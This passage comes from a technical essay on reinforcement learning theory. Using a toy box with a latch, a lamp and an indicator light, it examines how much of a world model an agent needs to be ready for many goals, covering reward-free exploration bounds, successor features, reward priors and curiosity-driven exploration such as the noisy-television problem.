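A bet that the indicator will keep its colour has $m=0.4$, so the agent loses 0.89 of what it could have won each time it picks the wrong side. When the odds are nearly even, it loses almost nothing by picking the wrong side. Low average regret therefore means that the agent rarely picks the wrong side of a lopsided bet.

When the agent sees the whole state, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities on average. With a thousand attempts per bet and an average regret of 0.02, the average error is at most about 0.085, plus a small correction. Individual errors can be much larger, though. Three quarters of the box's 192 transitions never happen, and an agent that knew which ones those were and little else could be off by a third on each of the others and still meet the bound.

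For cases where part of the state is hidden, Nayebi defines a *test* as a sequence of actions plus an event to look for in the agent's later observations. If a panel covers the latch, for example, one test is to press A and see whether the lamp changes. Even-money bets on tests aren't enough to recover the agent's full predictions, because an agent makes the same bet whether it gives the event a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. So he also lets the agent choose between the test and a lottery with known odds. With $K$ lotteries at evenly spaced odds and average regret $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of the recovered predictions is at most $2\bar\delta+\tfrac{1}{4K^2}$. With ten lotteries and an agent that has zero regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05.

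His result about memory is more directly relevant to abstraction. Suppose the hidden latch started open and the agent has since pressed B once or twice. The lamp looks the same in both cases, but A will work only after two presses. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must place the same bet in both, and it will lose one of them. If the evaluation consisted only of pairs like this, its average regret would be at least one half. In general, the regret grows with how often the memory merges histories that require opposite, confident bets. An agent that wins such bets must therefore distinguish those histories in its memory.

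### The good regulator theorem

The claim that competence requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which respond to disturbances in a system to keep some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they argued that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

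The title became famous, and the theorem is much weaker than the title. As Richens and colleagues explain, what Conant and Ashby actually show is that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. They then call this fixed response a model. But the response can be the same in every state. If the box's lamp is on and the regulator's job is to keep it on, it can wait forever. That is perfect regulation, and it contains no information about the latch or the buttons. (A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows for random outcomes.)

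John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives a condition under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator observes the system and has to store what it has learned in a limited memory before it finds out which of many games it will play. It can't store just the right response, because the right response depends on the game. The regulator that waits forever, for example, fails if one of the games is to switch the lamp off. If the games are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows optimal play holds the regulator's probabilities for the states of the system, which is a model in a useful sense.

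This anticipates the later theorems, since an unknown game plays the same role as an unknown goal. Varied games force the regulator to keep information, but the simplicity comes from Wentworth's further requirement that the memory be as small as possible, which makes the regulator discard the rest.

### What the experience costs

An agent that must know nearly every transition has to see each one often enough to estimate it. Jin and colleagues calculated how many episodes of reward-free exploration an agent needs to be ready for any reward function. Suppose the device has $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the most reward the agent may lose per episode.

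Random button-pressing is a poor way to explore, since a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant state. Their algorithm instead invents rewards of its own:

1. For each state and each time step, it creates a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward, which are simply policies for getting there.
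2. It changes each of these policies so that, on arrival, the agent picks an action at random.
3. It pools all the policies, draws one at random for each new episode, and records what happens.
4. When the real reward arrives, it estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and plans with the estimates.

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could collect enough data about them. The algorithm can neglect a state if even the best policy reaches it with a probability below $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, because such a state can add very little to any reward. For every other state, the pooled policies take each action there at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as the policy that takes it there most often. This data is enough for any number of rewards, including rewards invented after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones.

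Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes is:

| Setting | Episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Reward known from the start | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any later reward, using the algorithm above | $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any later reward, the least that any algorithm can need | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ |

Being ready for every reward thus multiplies the amount of experience needed by the number of states. For a panel of ten switches, which has 1,024 states, that means about a thousand times as much. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, later removed almost all of the dependence on episode length by measuring $\epsilon$ relative to the total reward, but the $S^2$ factor remained, as the lower bound requires.

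A button that sends the device to one of a thousand final states with nearly equal probabilities shows where the extra $S$ comes from. An agent that knows the reward for each final state only needs to estimate the button's average reward, a single number. An agent that doesn't know the rewards may later face a reward for any subset of the final states, so it must learn how the probability is spread over all thousand. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound with a device that has many such buttons in many different places.

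This is a worst case, and the box is far from it. Each press leads to one of only two states, so the counts settle quickly. The lower bound also relies on an unlimited number of possible rewards. Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor would disappear if the rewards were few and fixed in advance but hidden from the agent while it explored.

The penalty disappears in a *linear* Markov decision process, where each pair of state and action has a list of $d$ known features, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are weighted sums of these features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) gives an algorithm that needs about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes to prepare for any such reward. The paper also proves that an agent given its reward from the start can need at least $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The powers of $H$ still differ, but neither bound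 depends on the number of states, and preparing for every reward adds no extra factor of $d$.

A linear setting avoids less of the difficulty than it seems to, because the agent starts with the features, so somebody has already decided which aspects of the device matter. The box has 24 pairs of state and action but only eight different distributions over what comes next. If rewards depend only on where a press leads, eight features are enough. But an agent that has these features already knows which presses have the same effect, which is a good part of what it was supposed to find out.

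Exploration without an external reward also involves many rewards that the algorithm creates itself. Jin and colleagues create one for every state and time step. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) has the agent compute a reward from its own uncertainty, so that it heads for whatever it is least certain about. This intrinsic drive serves only to prepare the agent for external rewards.

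### An accurate model need not be an abstract one

The theorems support the conclusion that any agent able to serve every goal has a model. They don't show that the agent has found the right abstraction, because they establish the minimum it must know without identifying what it may discard.

A model can be simple because it is short, like the four rules that describe the box, or because it leaves something out, like the model that tracks only the latch and the lamp. A table of all 192 probabilities satisfies the theorem of Richens and colleagues just as well as the four rules do, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to find the short version. An agent that must be ready for every reward can also leave out almost nothing. Suppose a reward gives a point for pressing A when the light is green and for pressing B when it is red. The agent can't influence the light, and the light has no effect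 on the latch or the lamp, but an agent that has dropped the colour from its model will get about half the points it could. Of the eight consistent abstractions of the box, only the one that leaves out nothing is safe for every reward. Value-equivalent models collapse to the true model for much the same reason.

The theorems also take the list of states as given, and goals are statements about those states. On a screen like those in ARC-AGI-3, an agent ready for every goal would need to be ready for goals about individual screen images, and the proofs would give it no basis for treating a flickering corner as decoration.

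One reply is that agents don't need to be perfect at goals of unlimited depth. A real agent has a limited horizon and can tolerate some failure, which loosens the bounds, so there should be room to simplify.

The requirement leaves some room for error. Suppose an agent only has to bet on ten presses and is allowed to succeed half as often as the best agent. If it believes that the indicator never changes colour, it will make only one wrong bet, that all ten presses will leave the light green. That bet wins with probability 0.35, while the opposite bet wins with probability 0.65. Since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, the agent passes. It has simplified the rules of the box, but it still keeps track of the colour. A deterministic agent needs far more tolerance to forget the colour altogether. Suppose its first action is a bet on whether the light will be green or red on the next step. If it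 can't tell the colours apart, it will make the same bet whichever colour is showing, and for one of the colours it will succeed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. It can pass only if $\delta$ is at least 0.89, and an agent that flips a coin can pass only if $\delta$ is at least 0.44. This goal is just two sub-goals deep, so a short horizon doesn't help either.

Tolerance also gives the agent the wrong kind of freedom. It lets the agent be vague about probabilities and neglect what almost never happens, but the agent must still keep track of anything common and predictable, whether or not it is useful. The model keeps a meaningless colour but omits a fault that occurs once in a million presses, even though that fault may be the one thing the device's owner cares about. Jin and colleagues limit each step's reward to 1, so a rare state can't matter much, which gives them a better reason to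 neglect rare states than Richens and colleagues have. That reason would no longer hold if a reward could be a million points.

A more promising approach is to limit which goals count. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, start from *intents*, the intended results of an agent's actions, such as a block ending up in a robot's gripper. An action is an *affordance* in a given state if it is likely to have its intended result there. They proved that an agent that plans well with its affordances must have an accurate model of those state-action pairs, but the theorem doesn't require it to model any others. If the agent performs perfectly at depth 100, the typical error is about 0.05. The result still holds if the agent exceeds its regret limit on some tasks, as long as it does so less than half the time.

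They then used a language model as the world model for a simulated robot arm that had to gather blocks. One version of the planner considered any action, while the other considered only those the language model had first picked out as possible. With three blocks, the filtered version found a rewarding plan after an average of 2.75 simulated attempts and finished the task in five steps. The unfiltered version found no rewarding plan in its four attempts and had not finished after ten steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the filter and −0.84 without it. These averages come from only four runs, but the benefit of ignoring irrelevant actions is clear enough.

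This leaves out some actions, but for each action it keeps, the model still predicts the full next state, including the indicator. The researchers also wrote the arm's intents into the prompt, including the rule that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. Limiting the goals allows a simpler model, but whoever chooses the goals also determines which details the model keeps.

Nayebi makes this dependence exact by proving that, under certain conditions, the tests determine the abstraction completely. Suppose two agents have close to zero regret on the same collection of tests, neither remembers any distinction that the confident bets don't require, and the tests can expose every distinction that those bets do require. Then the two agents' memories must divide up the tested histories in the same way, apart from the labels they use. For example, if the agents see the box only at every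 second step and have to remember it in between, tests about the latch and the lamp would give both agents the same four memory states. Adding a confident bet on the colour of the light would split each of the four in two.

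## What if some rewards are taken to be likelier than others?

An agent that must be ready for every reward has to track the latch, the lamp and the indicator, but a reward prior can change that. Suppose 90% of the tasks the agent may later face give a point for every step with the lamp on, and the other 10% give a point for every step on which the lamp matches the indicator. On a matching task with the latch open, an agent that sees the indicator can set the lamp to match it and score 0.9 per step, because the indicator changes colour one time in ten, while an agent that ignores the indicator scores 0.5.

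The table shows how many points per step an agent loses in the long run by using a smaller model, assuming the lamp starts out on half the time.

| What the agent tracks | Lamp tasks | Matching tasks | Worst case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Latch, and whether lamp and indicator agree | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Latch and lamp | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
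| Latch, lamp and indicator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can tolerate a loss of 0.05 points per step and judges models by their worst task, it has to keep the indicator, because a model of only the latch and lamp loses more than that. If it judges models by their average loss across tasks, it can drop the indicator as long as matching tasks make up no more than an eighth of the total.

The average loss doesn't show that the agent does no better than guessing on one task in ten. The average also depends on the size of the rewards. If matching tasks made up only 1% of the total but gave ten points a step, the average loss would again be 0.04. So a reward prior has to specify how large the rewards are in each task as well as how often the task comes up.

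### Abstractions that hold for most tasks

In *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues (2018) use a distribution of tasks to decide which states to merge. With one known reward, an agent might merge two states if they have the same $Q^*$ for every action. With many possible tasks, it can merge them if these values match with probability at least $1-\delta$ on a randomly drawn task. They call the result a PAC abstraction, after "probably approximately correct" in learning theory.

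Two states of the box that differ only in the indicator's colour have the same values on every lamp task, and lamp tasks make up 90% of tasks. The agent merges such states when $\delta=0.1$, leaving four states, but keeps all eight when $\delta=0.05$. The rule depends only on how many tasks two states differ on, so the agent would make the same choice whether it stood to lose 0.4 points a step or 400 by confusing them.

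Merging states that are only roughly alike causes a further problem. If three states have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the middle one can join either neighbour, but all three can't share a group. Abel and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to *transitive* conditions, under which this can't happen and an algorithm can find the best grouping efficiently. (Rounding values before comparing them is one way to get a transitive condition.)

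According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can estimate transitive PAC abstractions from a finite number of tasks it has sampled and solved, and these abstractions preserve near-optimal behaviour on average. This only helps an agent that has already had rewards. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the guarantee also applies only in tabular settings, where the agent can list its states one by one. In simple domains, the abstractions reduced the experience agents needed, but Abel and colleagues also found pathological cases in which abstraction made things worse.

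### Successor features

An agent without sample tasks can still prepare for a family of rewards at once. One method, *successor features*, starts with a list of numerical features $\varphi(s)$ for each state $s$. On the box, let $K$ be $+1$ if the latch is open and $-1$ if it is shut, $L$ be $+1$ if the lamp is on and $-1$ if it is off, and $I$ be $+1$ for green and $-1$ for red. If the features are $(1, L, LI)$, the lamp reward $\frac{1+L}{2}$ and the matching reward $\frac{1+LI}{2}$ are both weighted sums of the features, with weights $z$.

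Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, set out the procedure:

1. Before any reward arrives, the agent learns, for many different weights $z$, how much of each feature it will accumulate if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a policy $\pi_z$:
$$\psi(s,a,z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\varphi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi_z\right].$$
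The policy $\pi_z$ always picks the action with the largest $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$.
2. When a reward arrives, the agent uses a sample of states labelled with their rewards to find the weights that fit best. This is ordinary linear regression: $z_r=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\varphi r]$.
3. It follows $\pi_{z_r}$, with no further planning or practice.

This works because a policy's total reward is the same weighted sum of the features it accumulates. If the reward lies in the *span* of the features, that is, if some weighted sum of them reproduces it exactly, the policy is optimal.

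When a reward lies outside the span of the agent's features, the agent pursues the closest reward those features can express. Suppose all eight states are equally common in its data and it now earns a point whenever the latch is open. The best fit to this reward is a constant of one half, so the agent has no reason to open the latch. But the agent can still act perfectly if the fit omits only a term it can't change. For example, a reward of one point when the lamp is lit and the indicator is green equals $\frac{1+L+I+LI}{4}$. The fit leaves out $\frac{I}{4}$, which doesn't affect the agent's choices because it can't change the indicator.

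A few good features can therefore cover many tasks. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of $n$ positions on which the agent steps left or right. With only two features, the sine and cosine of its angle, the agent can reach any position optimally, whereas the obvious method uses one feature per position. The fit to a reward at a single position is a smooth curve that peaks there, and the agent moves toward the peak. But if two opposite positions have equal rewards, their curves cancel, and the resulting flat fit doesn't direct the agent to either.

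### Forward-backward representations

Someone still has to supply the features. A *forward-backward representation* learns them from the dynamics instead. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of future visits to state $s'$, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by the rewards and adding them up gives the value of the policy $\pi$ for any reward. The method approximates the visits by a product of two short vectors:

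$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often the state $s'$ appears in the data, $F$ summarises where the agent is heading, and $B$ summarises a state as a destination. Given a reward function $r$, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over its data to get $z_r$ and picks the action with the largest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. To reach one particular state, it uses that state's $B$ as $z_r$.

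If the product were exact, the agent would be optimal for every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact product needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are pairs of state and action. That is 24 entries for the box and infinitely many for a device with continuous dials. With any shorter vectors, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

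That is a worst-case result, and the average is much better. Touati and colleagues tested eleven methods on 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated walking bodies. The agents learned from recorded data without rewards, using 50 features (100 in the maze). Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the task's reward supplied. Successor features based on patterns that vary slowly along the recorded paths came second, at 74%. The agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates were poor features in the maze, even though they describe its position completely, because a weighted sum of them has no peak at an interior goal.

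### The best features for a broad prior

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked out which features give the best average result when almost nothing is known about the later tasks. He considered three priors:

- *Random goals:* one randomly drawn pair of state and action carries all the reward.
- *Gaussian rewards:* every pair gets an independent reward from a bell curve.
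- *Scattered rewards:* a random number of pairs get rewards of random size, and possibly random sign.

His agent has a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the one that collected its data, and pays a penalty for departing from it. The criterion is the average, over the prior, of

$$G_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

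The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from those of the reference policy. Ollivier assumes that the penalty $T$ is large, so the agent departs only slightly from the reference policy. His results are accurate to within an error that shrinks as $1/T^2$.

An action's *advantage* is how much more reward it leads to than the reference policy's average choice in the same state, if the agent follows the reference policy afterwards. Ollivier proved that, for small tilts, the most an agent can gain from knowing a reward is proportional to the average squared advantage. The best $d$ features are therefore the $d$ independent patterns of reward with the largest squared advantages for their size.

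When actions have certain outcomes, these patterns have an explicit form. Let $P_{\pi_0}$ be the transition probabilities between pairs under the reference policy, and let $\Delta=\mathrm{Id}-\gamma P_{\pi_0}$, so that $\Delta^{-1}$ turns rewards into values. The best features are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues (the patterns that an operator stretches the most without changing their shape) of

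$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^*-(1-\gamma^2)(\Delta^{-1})^*\Delta^{-1}.$$

The starred term plays the same role for the process run backwards in time. If the agent gives weight to rewards far in the future, with $\gamma$ close to 1, the best features are broad patterns that vary slowly across the device. If it counts only immediate rewards, the best features are fine contrasts between actions in the same state.

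The box's indicator is random, so it needs the general criterion based on advantages. Suppose the reference policy presses A, presses B and waits equally often, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and rewards depend only on the state. The best features are then, in order:

| Pattern of reward | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| Lamp, with more weight when the latch is shut | 46% |
| Latch | 18% |
| Agreement of lamp and indicator, with more weight when the latch is shut | 13% |
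| Agreement of latch and indicator | 10% |
| Two further mixtures | 13% |
| Indicator alone | 0% |

An agent with room for two features keeps the lamp and latch patterns, and it needs only the model of latch and lamp to predict them. This prior gives no special weight to lamp tasks, yet it leads to the same abstraction as the prior with 90% lamp tasks. The indicator alone comes last because no action affects it.

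The order of the patterns depends on the dynamics. If the indicator changed colour only once in a thousand steps, matching the lamp to it would earn reward for much longer, and the agreement pattern would rank almost as high as the lamp pattern. The same agent would then keep both patterns and would have to model all eight states to predict them.

### Why three priors give the same features

Random goals and Gaussian rewards require the same features, even though they are very different tasks, because the gain is quadratic in the reward for small tilts. The gain has the form $r^\top\mathcal{A}\,r$, where the matrix $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the device and the reference policy. The average gain therefore depends on the prior only through its *second moments*, the average products $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,r(y)]$ of the rewards at any two places $x$ and $y$.

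If the box's eight states are equally common, a random goal puts a reward of 8 on one state, because Ollivier scales a goal's reward by how rare the goal is. The average squared reward in each state is $64/8=8$, and the product of the rewards in two different states is always zero. Independent Gaussian rewards with variance 8 give the same averages. Scattered rewards multiply all these averages by a constant and may add the same amount to each. That extra amount is equivalent to a reward that is the same in every state, which gives no action an advantage.

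The agreement shows that it doesn't matter whether rewards are dense or sparse, as long as rewards in different places are unrelated. The three priors may still not be neutral, because if neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, the second moments change, and the best features can change too.

All three priors also depend on how often each state appears in the data. An agent that had seldom opened the latch would have a different prior over rewards for the same box. Ollivier defends this by pointing out that states drawn from data are at least realistic, whereas states drawn evenly from a large space may be irrelevant or impossible. This makes sense for a robot's joints, since most combinations of joint positions never occur. But the agent's exploration then influences which rewards it prepares for, so the choice of detail is no longer separate from the choice of experience.

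### Training on expected later performance

The agreement also relies on the agent staying close to its reference policy. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, drops that restriction and trains the features and policies to maximise expected performance on later tasks,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{z(r)}}(s_0)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the reward prior, $V$ is the value of the policy for that reward, and $z(r)$ is the short code that the agent computes from the reward. Many rewards must share a code, and Ollivier proved that the best policy for a code is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. If an agent had to give the lamp and matching rewards the same code, it would do best to keep the lamp on.

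He also showed that the regression step in successor features is optimal on average under a Gaussian prior that treats the rewards in different states as independent. Researchers who used the method without choosing a prior were in effect using this prior.

Without the reference policy, the priors no longer agree. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, values the future almost as much as the present, and has room for only one feature. For any Gaussian prior, the best feature uses the reward in just two states, and the agent goes to the better one. For random goals, a useful feature has to differ from state to state, because otherwise the agent couldn't tell where the goal is. Ollivier considers the two-state feature undesirable and attributes it to a mismatch between Gaussian rewards and the tasks people care about. He suggests mixing priors, which is easy because the loss for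 a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses.

He also proposes a compromise between the average and the worst case, in which the agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of its scores across tasks from its average score. On the box, ignoring the indicator lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.95 and raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0225. With $\lambda=1$, the adjusted score therefore falls by about 0.062. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the agent keeps the indicator after all, even though only 10% of the tasks are matching tasks.

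### Experiments on zero-shot control

In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) leave the prior over rewards for the designer to choose. They use an equal mixture of random goals, random linear functions and small random neural networks. A network learns to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a code, and to predict the rewards of other states from that code. The agent then learns a policy for every code. These agents often outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots.

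Frans and colleagues avoided completely random rewards because nothing can compress them, while Ollivier got useful features from such rewards. These findings are compatible because the two approaches compress different things. The agent needs a code of eight numbers to reconstruct a random reward on the box. If the code only has to help the agent act, it can leave out the uniform part and the indicator, and one of the remaining six numbers accounts for nearly half of the possible gain.

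However, a very even prior causes practical problems. Most methods train on weights $z$ drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that a simulated body can vary its behaviour in only a few of those directions. On most random tasks, every policy gets almost the same score, so the agent has little to learn from. If the number of features rises from 50 to 1,000 without adding any new behaviours, the average variance between policies falls by a factor of twenty.

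Their remedy is to take short stretches of recorded movement, compute which task each stretch would serve best, and train on tasks with a similar distribution. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average, and did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. With 750 or more features, agents trained on evenly spread tasks almost completely failed with two of the three bodies, while agents trained on the new tasks kept working. Mixing evenly spread tasks back in made almost every method worse.

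This is good evidence against spreading the training tasks evenly, but the tests were tasks such as walking, running and jumping. People chose these because a body can do them, and a prior based on recorded movement naturally favours them. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data.

Zheng and colleagues changed the learning method instead. In an ordinary forward-backward representation, $F$ and the policies depend on each other, and the method failed to converge to the right answer even for a process with three states. Their version learns only to predict which states the data-collecting policy reaches, then improves on that policy by a single step. Across ten domains it scored 24% higher on average. The score rose from 246 to 645 with a simulated four-legged body, but fell slightly, from 400 to 379, with a two-legged walker.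 On one task of moving a cube, it scored a tenth as much as the best competing method. A single step from the data-collecting policy is close to what Ollivier assumes in his theorem, so the results suggest that his assumption is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, though they also show that these agents are far from handling every reward.

### Does the prior bring the reward back?

One could object that a reward prior just supplies the missing reward in another form. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls forward-backward representations "pseudo reward-free" because the agent still needs codes for tasks while it trains. The objection is clearly right about the prior with 90% lamp tasks, because whoever chose that number decided that the indicator could be dropped. With equal numbers of lamp and matching tasks, the average loss would be 0.2 and the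 indicator would be kept.

The natural reply is that a broad prior assumes much less. The agent with Gaussian rewards ranked the lamp above the indicator without being told that lamps were important. It did so because of how the buttons work and because none of its actions change the indicator. Ollivier makes the general point that even a prior with no information about the tasks leads to informative features, because the environment's dynamics determine which features are selected.

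This reply is convincing about the order in which an agent should drop details. It doesn't settle how many to drop, since an agent with room for six features of the box would keep everything that could affect its choices. Someone has to set the cut-off, through either a limit on memory or a tolerance for loss. The broad prior also assumes a list of states, a weight for each, and a willingness to trade losses on one task against gains on another.

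On large problems, even researchers who want to avoid assumptions about the tasks tend to add some. Touati and colleagues think that a prior "seems unavoidable" there. They describe an agent that receives whole images as input to $F$ but only its own position as input to $B$. It can prepare for any reward that depends on position, and for no others. On the box, giving $B$ only the latch and the lamp would remove the indicator, just as a reward would.

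The prior can come from a designer, from recorded behaviour, as in Bendib's experiments, or, in animals, from evolution. But making the prior broader does not ensure that the agent keeps a detail that matters greatly on a few tasks. If the red light warns of overheating, an agent that has the Gaussian prior and can keep only two features will drop the light, because that prior gives a reward for heeding the warning no more weight than any other reward pattern of the same size.

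## What do curiosity drives reward, and what kind of model do they leave behind?

The choice of reward prior determines much of the detail that the agent will keep. A curious agent needs no list of possible tasks, because it computes a reward from its own learning. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published two such rewards, one for a model's mistakes and one for improvements in its reliability. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that he tested curiosity against random search in toy worlds with over 100 states.

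Most later versions use the same loop. The agent takes a step, trains its model on the result, computes a curiosity reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more of it.

### Six curiosity rewards

In these formulas, $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters at time $t$.

- *State novelty* is high for states the agent has seldom visited. A common form is $r=1/\sqrt{N(s')}$, where $N(s')$ counts the visits. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so there the agent can use the distance to the most similar images in its memory.
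- *Prediction error* is the model's surprise at what happened, $r=-\log_2 P_{\theta_t}(s'\mid s,a)$. With images, it is usually the distance between the predicted image and the real one.
- *Disagreement* needs an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights and learn from the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions, $r=\mathrm{Var}_i[f_i(s,a)]$.
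- *Information gain* needs a probability distribution over the model's parameters. The reward is how far the new observation moves that distribution, $r=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid D,s')\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$, where $D$ is all earlier experience.
- *Learning progress* is the fall in the model's error $e$ on a step after the model trains on it, $r=e(s,a,s'\mid\theta_t)-e(s,a,s'\mid\theta_{t+1})$. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a cheap approximation to information gain.
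- *Compression progress*, also Schmidhuber's idea, is the number of bits the agent saves on its whole history $h$ when its model improves, $r=L(h\mid\theta_t)-L(h\mid\theta_{t+1})$. Here $L$ is the length of the shortest record of $h$ that the agent can write with the model's help.

An agent can compute disagreement before it acts, so it can choose actions that lead to disagreement. It learns its prediction error only after acting, so it has to forecast the error to plan towards it. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) trained a second network, the "self-model", to make this forecast. The self-model took the current view and a possible action and predicted the world model's errors over the next few steps. The agent then favoured the actions with the largest predicted errors.

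### What the agent earns from the light

The table shows an agent's average reward for one more look at the indicator light, if the light has changed colour on a tenth of the steps so far. The agent already knows what both of the box's buttons do, but not how often the light changes. It starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then counts the changes.

| Drive | First look | After 10 looks | After 100 looks | In the end |
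| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error (bits) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0.42 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.28 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Novelty of the colour | 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0 |

Over a thousand looks, the agent would earn about 470 bits from prediction error and fewer than 5 from information gain. Once the agent knows the light's rate, the light becomes no more predictable, so the surprise never stops. Disagreement fades at the same pace as information gain. After a hundred looks, the information gain in bits is roughly eight times the variance, which is why an ensemble can be used in place of a full probability distribution over models.

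Compression progress depends on when the agent notices a pattern. If it has recorded a thousand steps without noticing any, its record takes 3,000 bits, one per step for each of the latch, lamp and light. Working out what button B does makes the latch predictable and saves about 1,000 bits. Working out what button A does saves another 1,000. Noticing that the light usually keeps its colour saves 531. No model can save the light's other 469 bits, so the agent gets no further reward from it.

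Each rule also takes some bits to write down. If the light's rule takes 20 bits, it will have saved at least that many after 38 steps. The rule's length is fixed while the saving grows with the record, so an agent that keeps adding to its record will eventually include every regularity it can find, useful or not.

Compression progress is also hard to pursue in practice. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, praise it as a curiosity signal but write that nobody yet knows how to predict and optimise it efficiently. (The problem is still live: *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) proposes interestingness as a guide to where the progress will come from.)

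### The noisy television

The endless 0.47 bits don't affect the agent's choices in the current box, because it sees the light whatever it does and every action earns the same bonus. They would matter if the agent had to choose between watching the light and doing something else. If a flap covered the light, for example, the agent would have to use a step to lift it and see the colour. Once the agent knew the buttons, pressing them would earn no surprise, while lifting the flap would earn 0.47 bits every time. An agent that seeks prediction error would keep lifting the flap forever, even if the box had a third button it had yet to find.

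Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*, after the example of an agent that gets stuck watching a screen full of static. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish the version where the television is already on from one where the agent holds the remote control and can set off the noise itself. They describe the underlying mistake as confusing *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it would not.

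Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a clean test of it. Their agent moves around a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the right half, where the agent starts, every visit produces a new random pattern. The world model has to predict the pattern from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured its average error on the left half:

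| What the agent earned a reward for | Error on the learnable half |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the pattern | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, one step at a time | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error above a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

Both novelty rows use *random network distillation*, in which a network learns to imitate another network with fixed random weights. It imitates badly on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures novelty. An agent that looks for new patterns keeps finding them in the random half, while one that looks for new positions eventually runs out. So even novelty depends on what someone chooses to count as a state.

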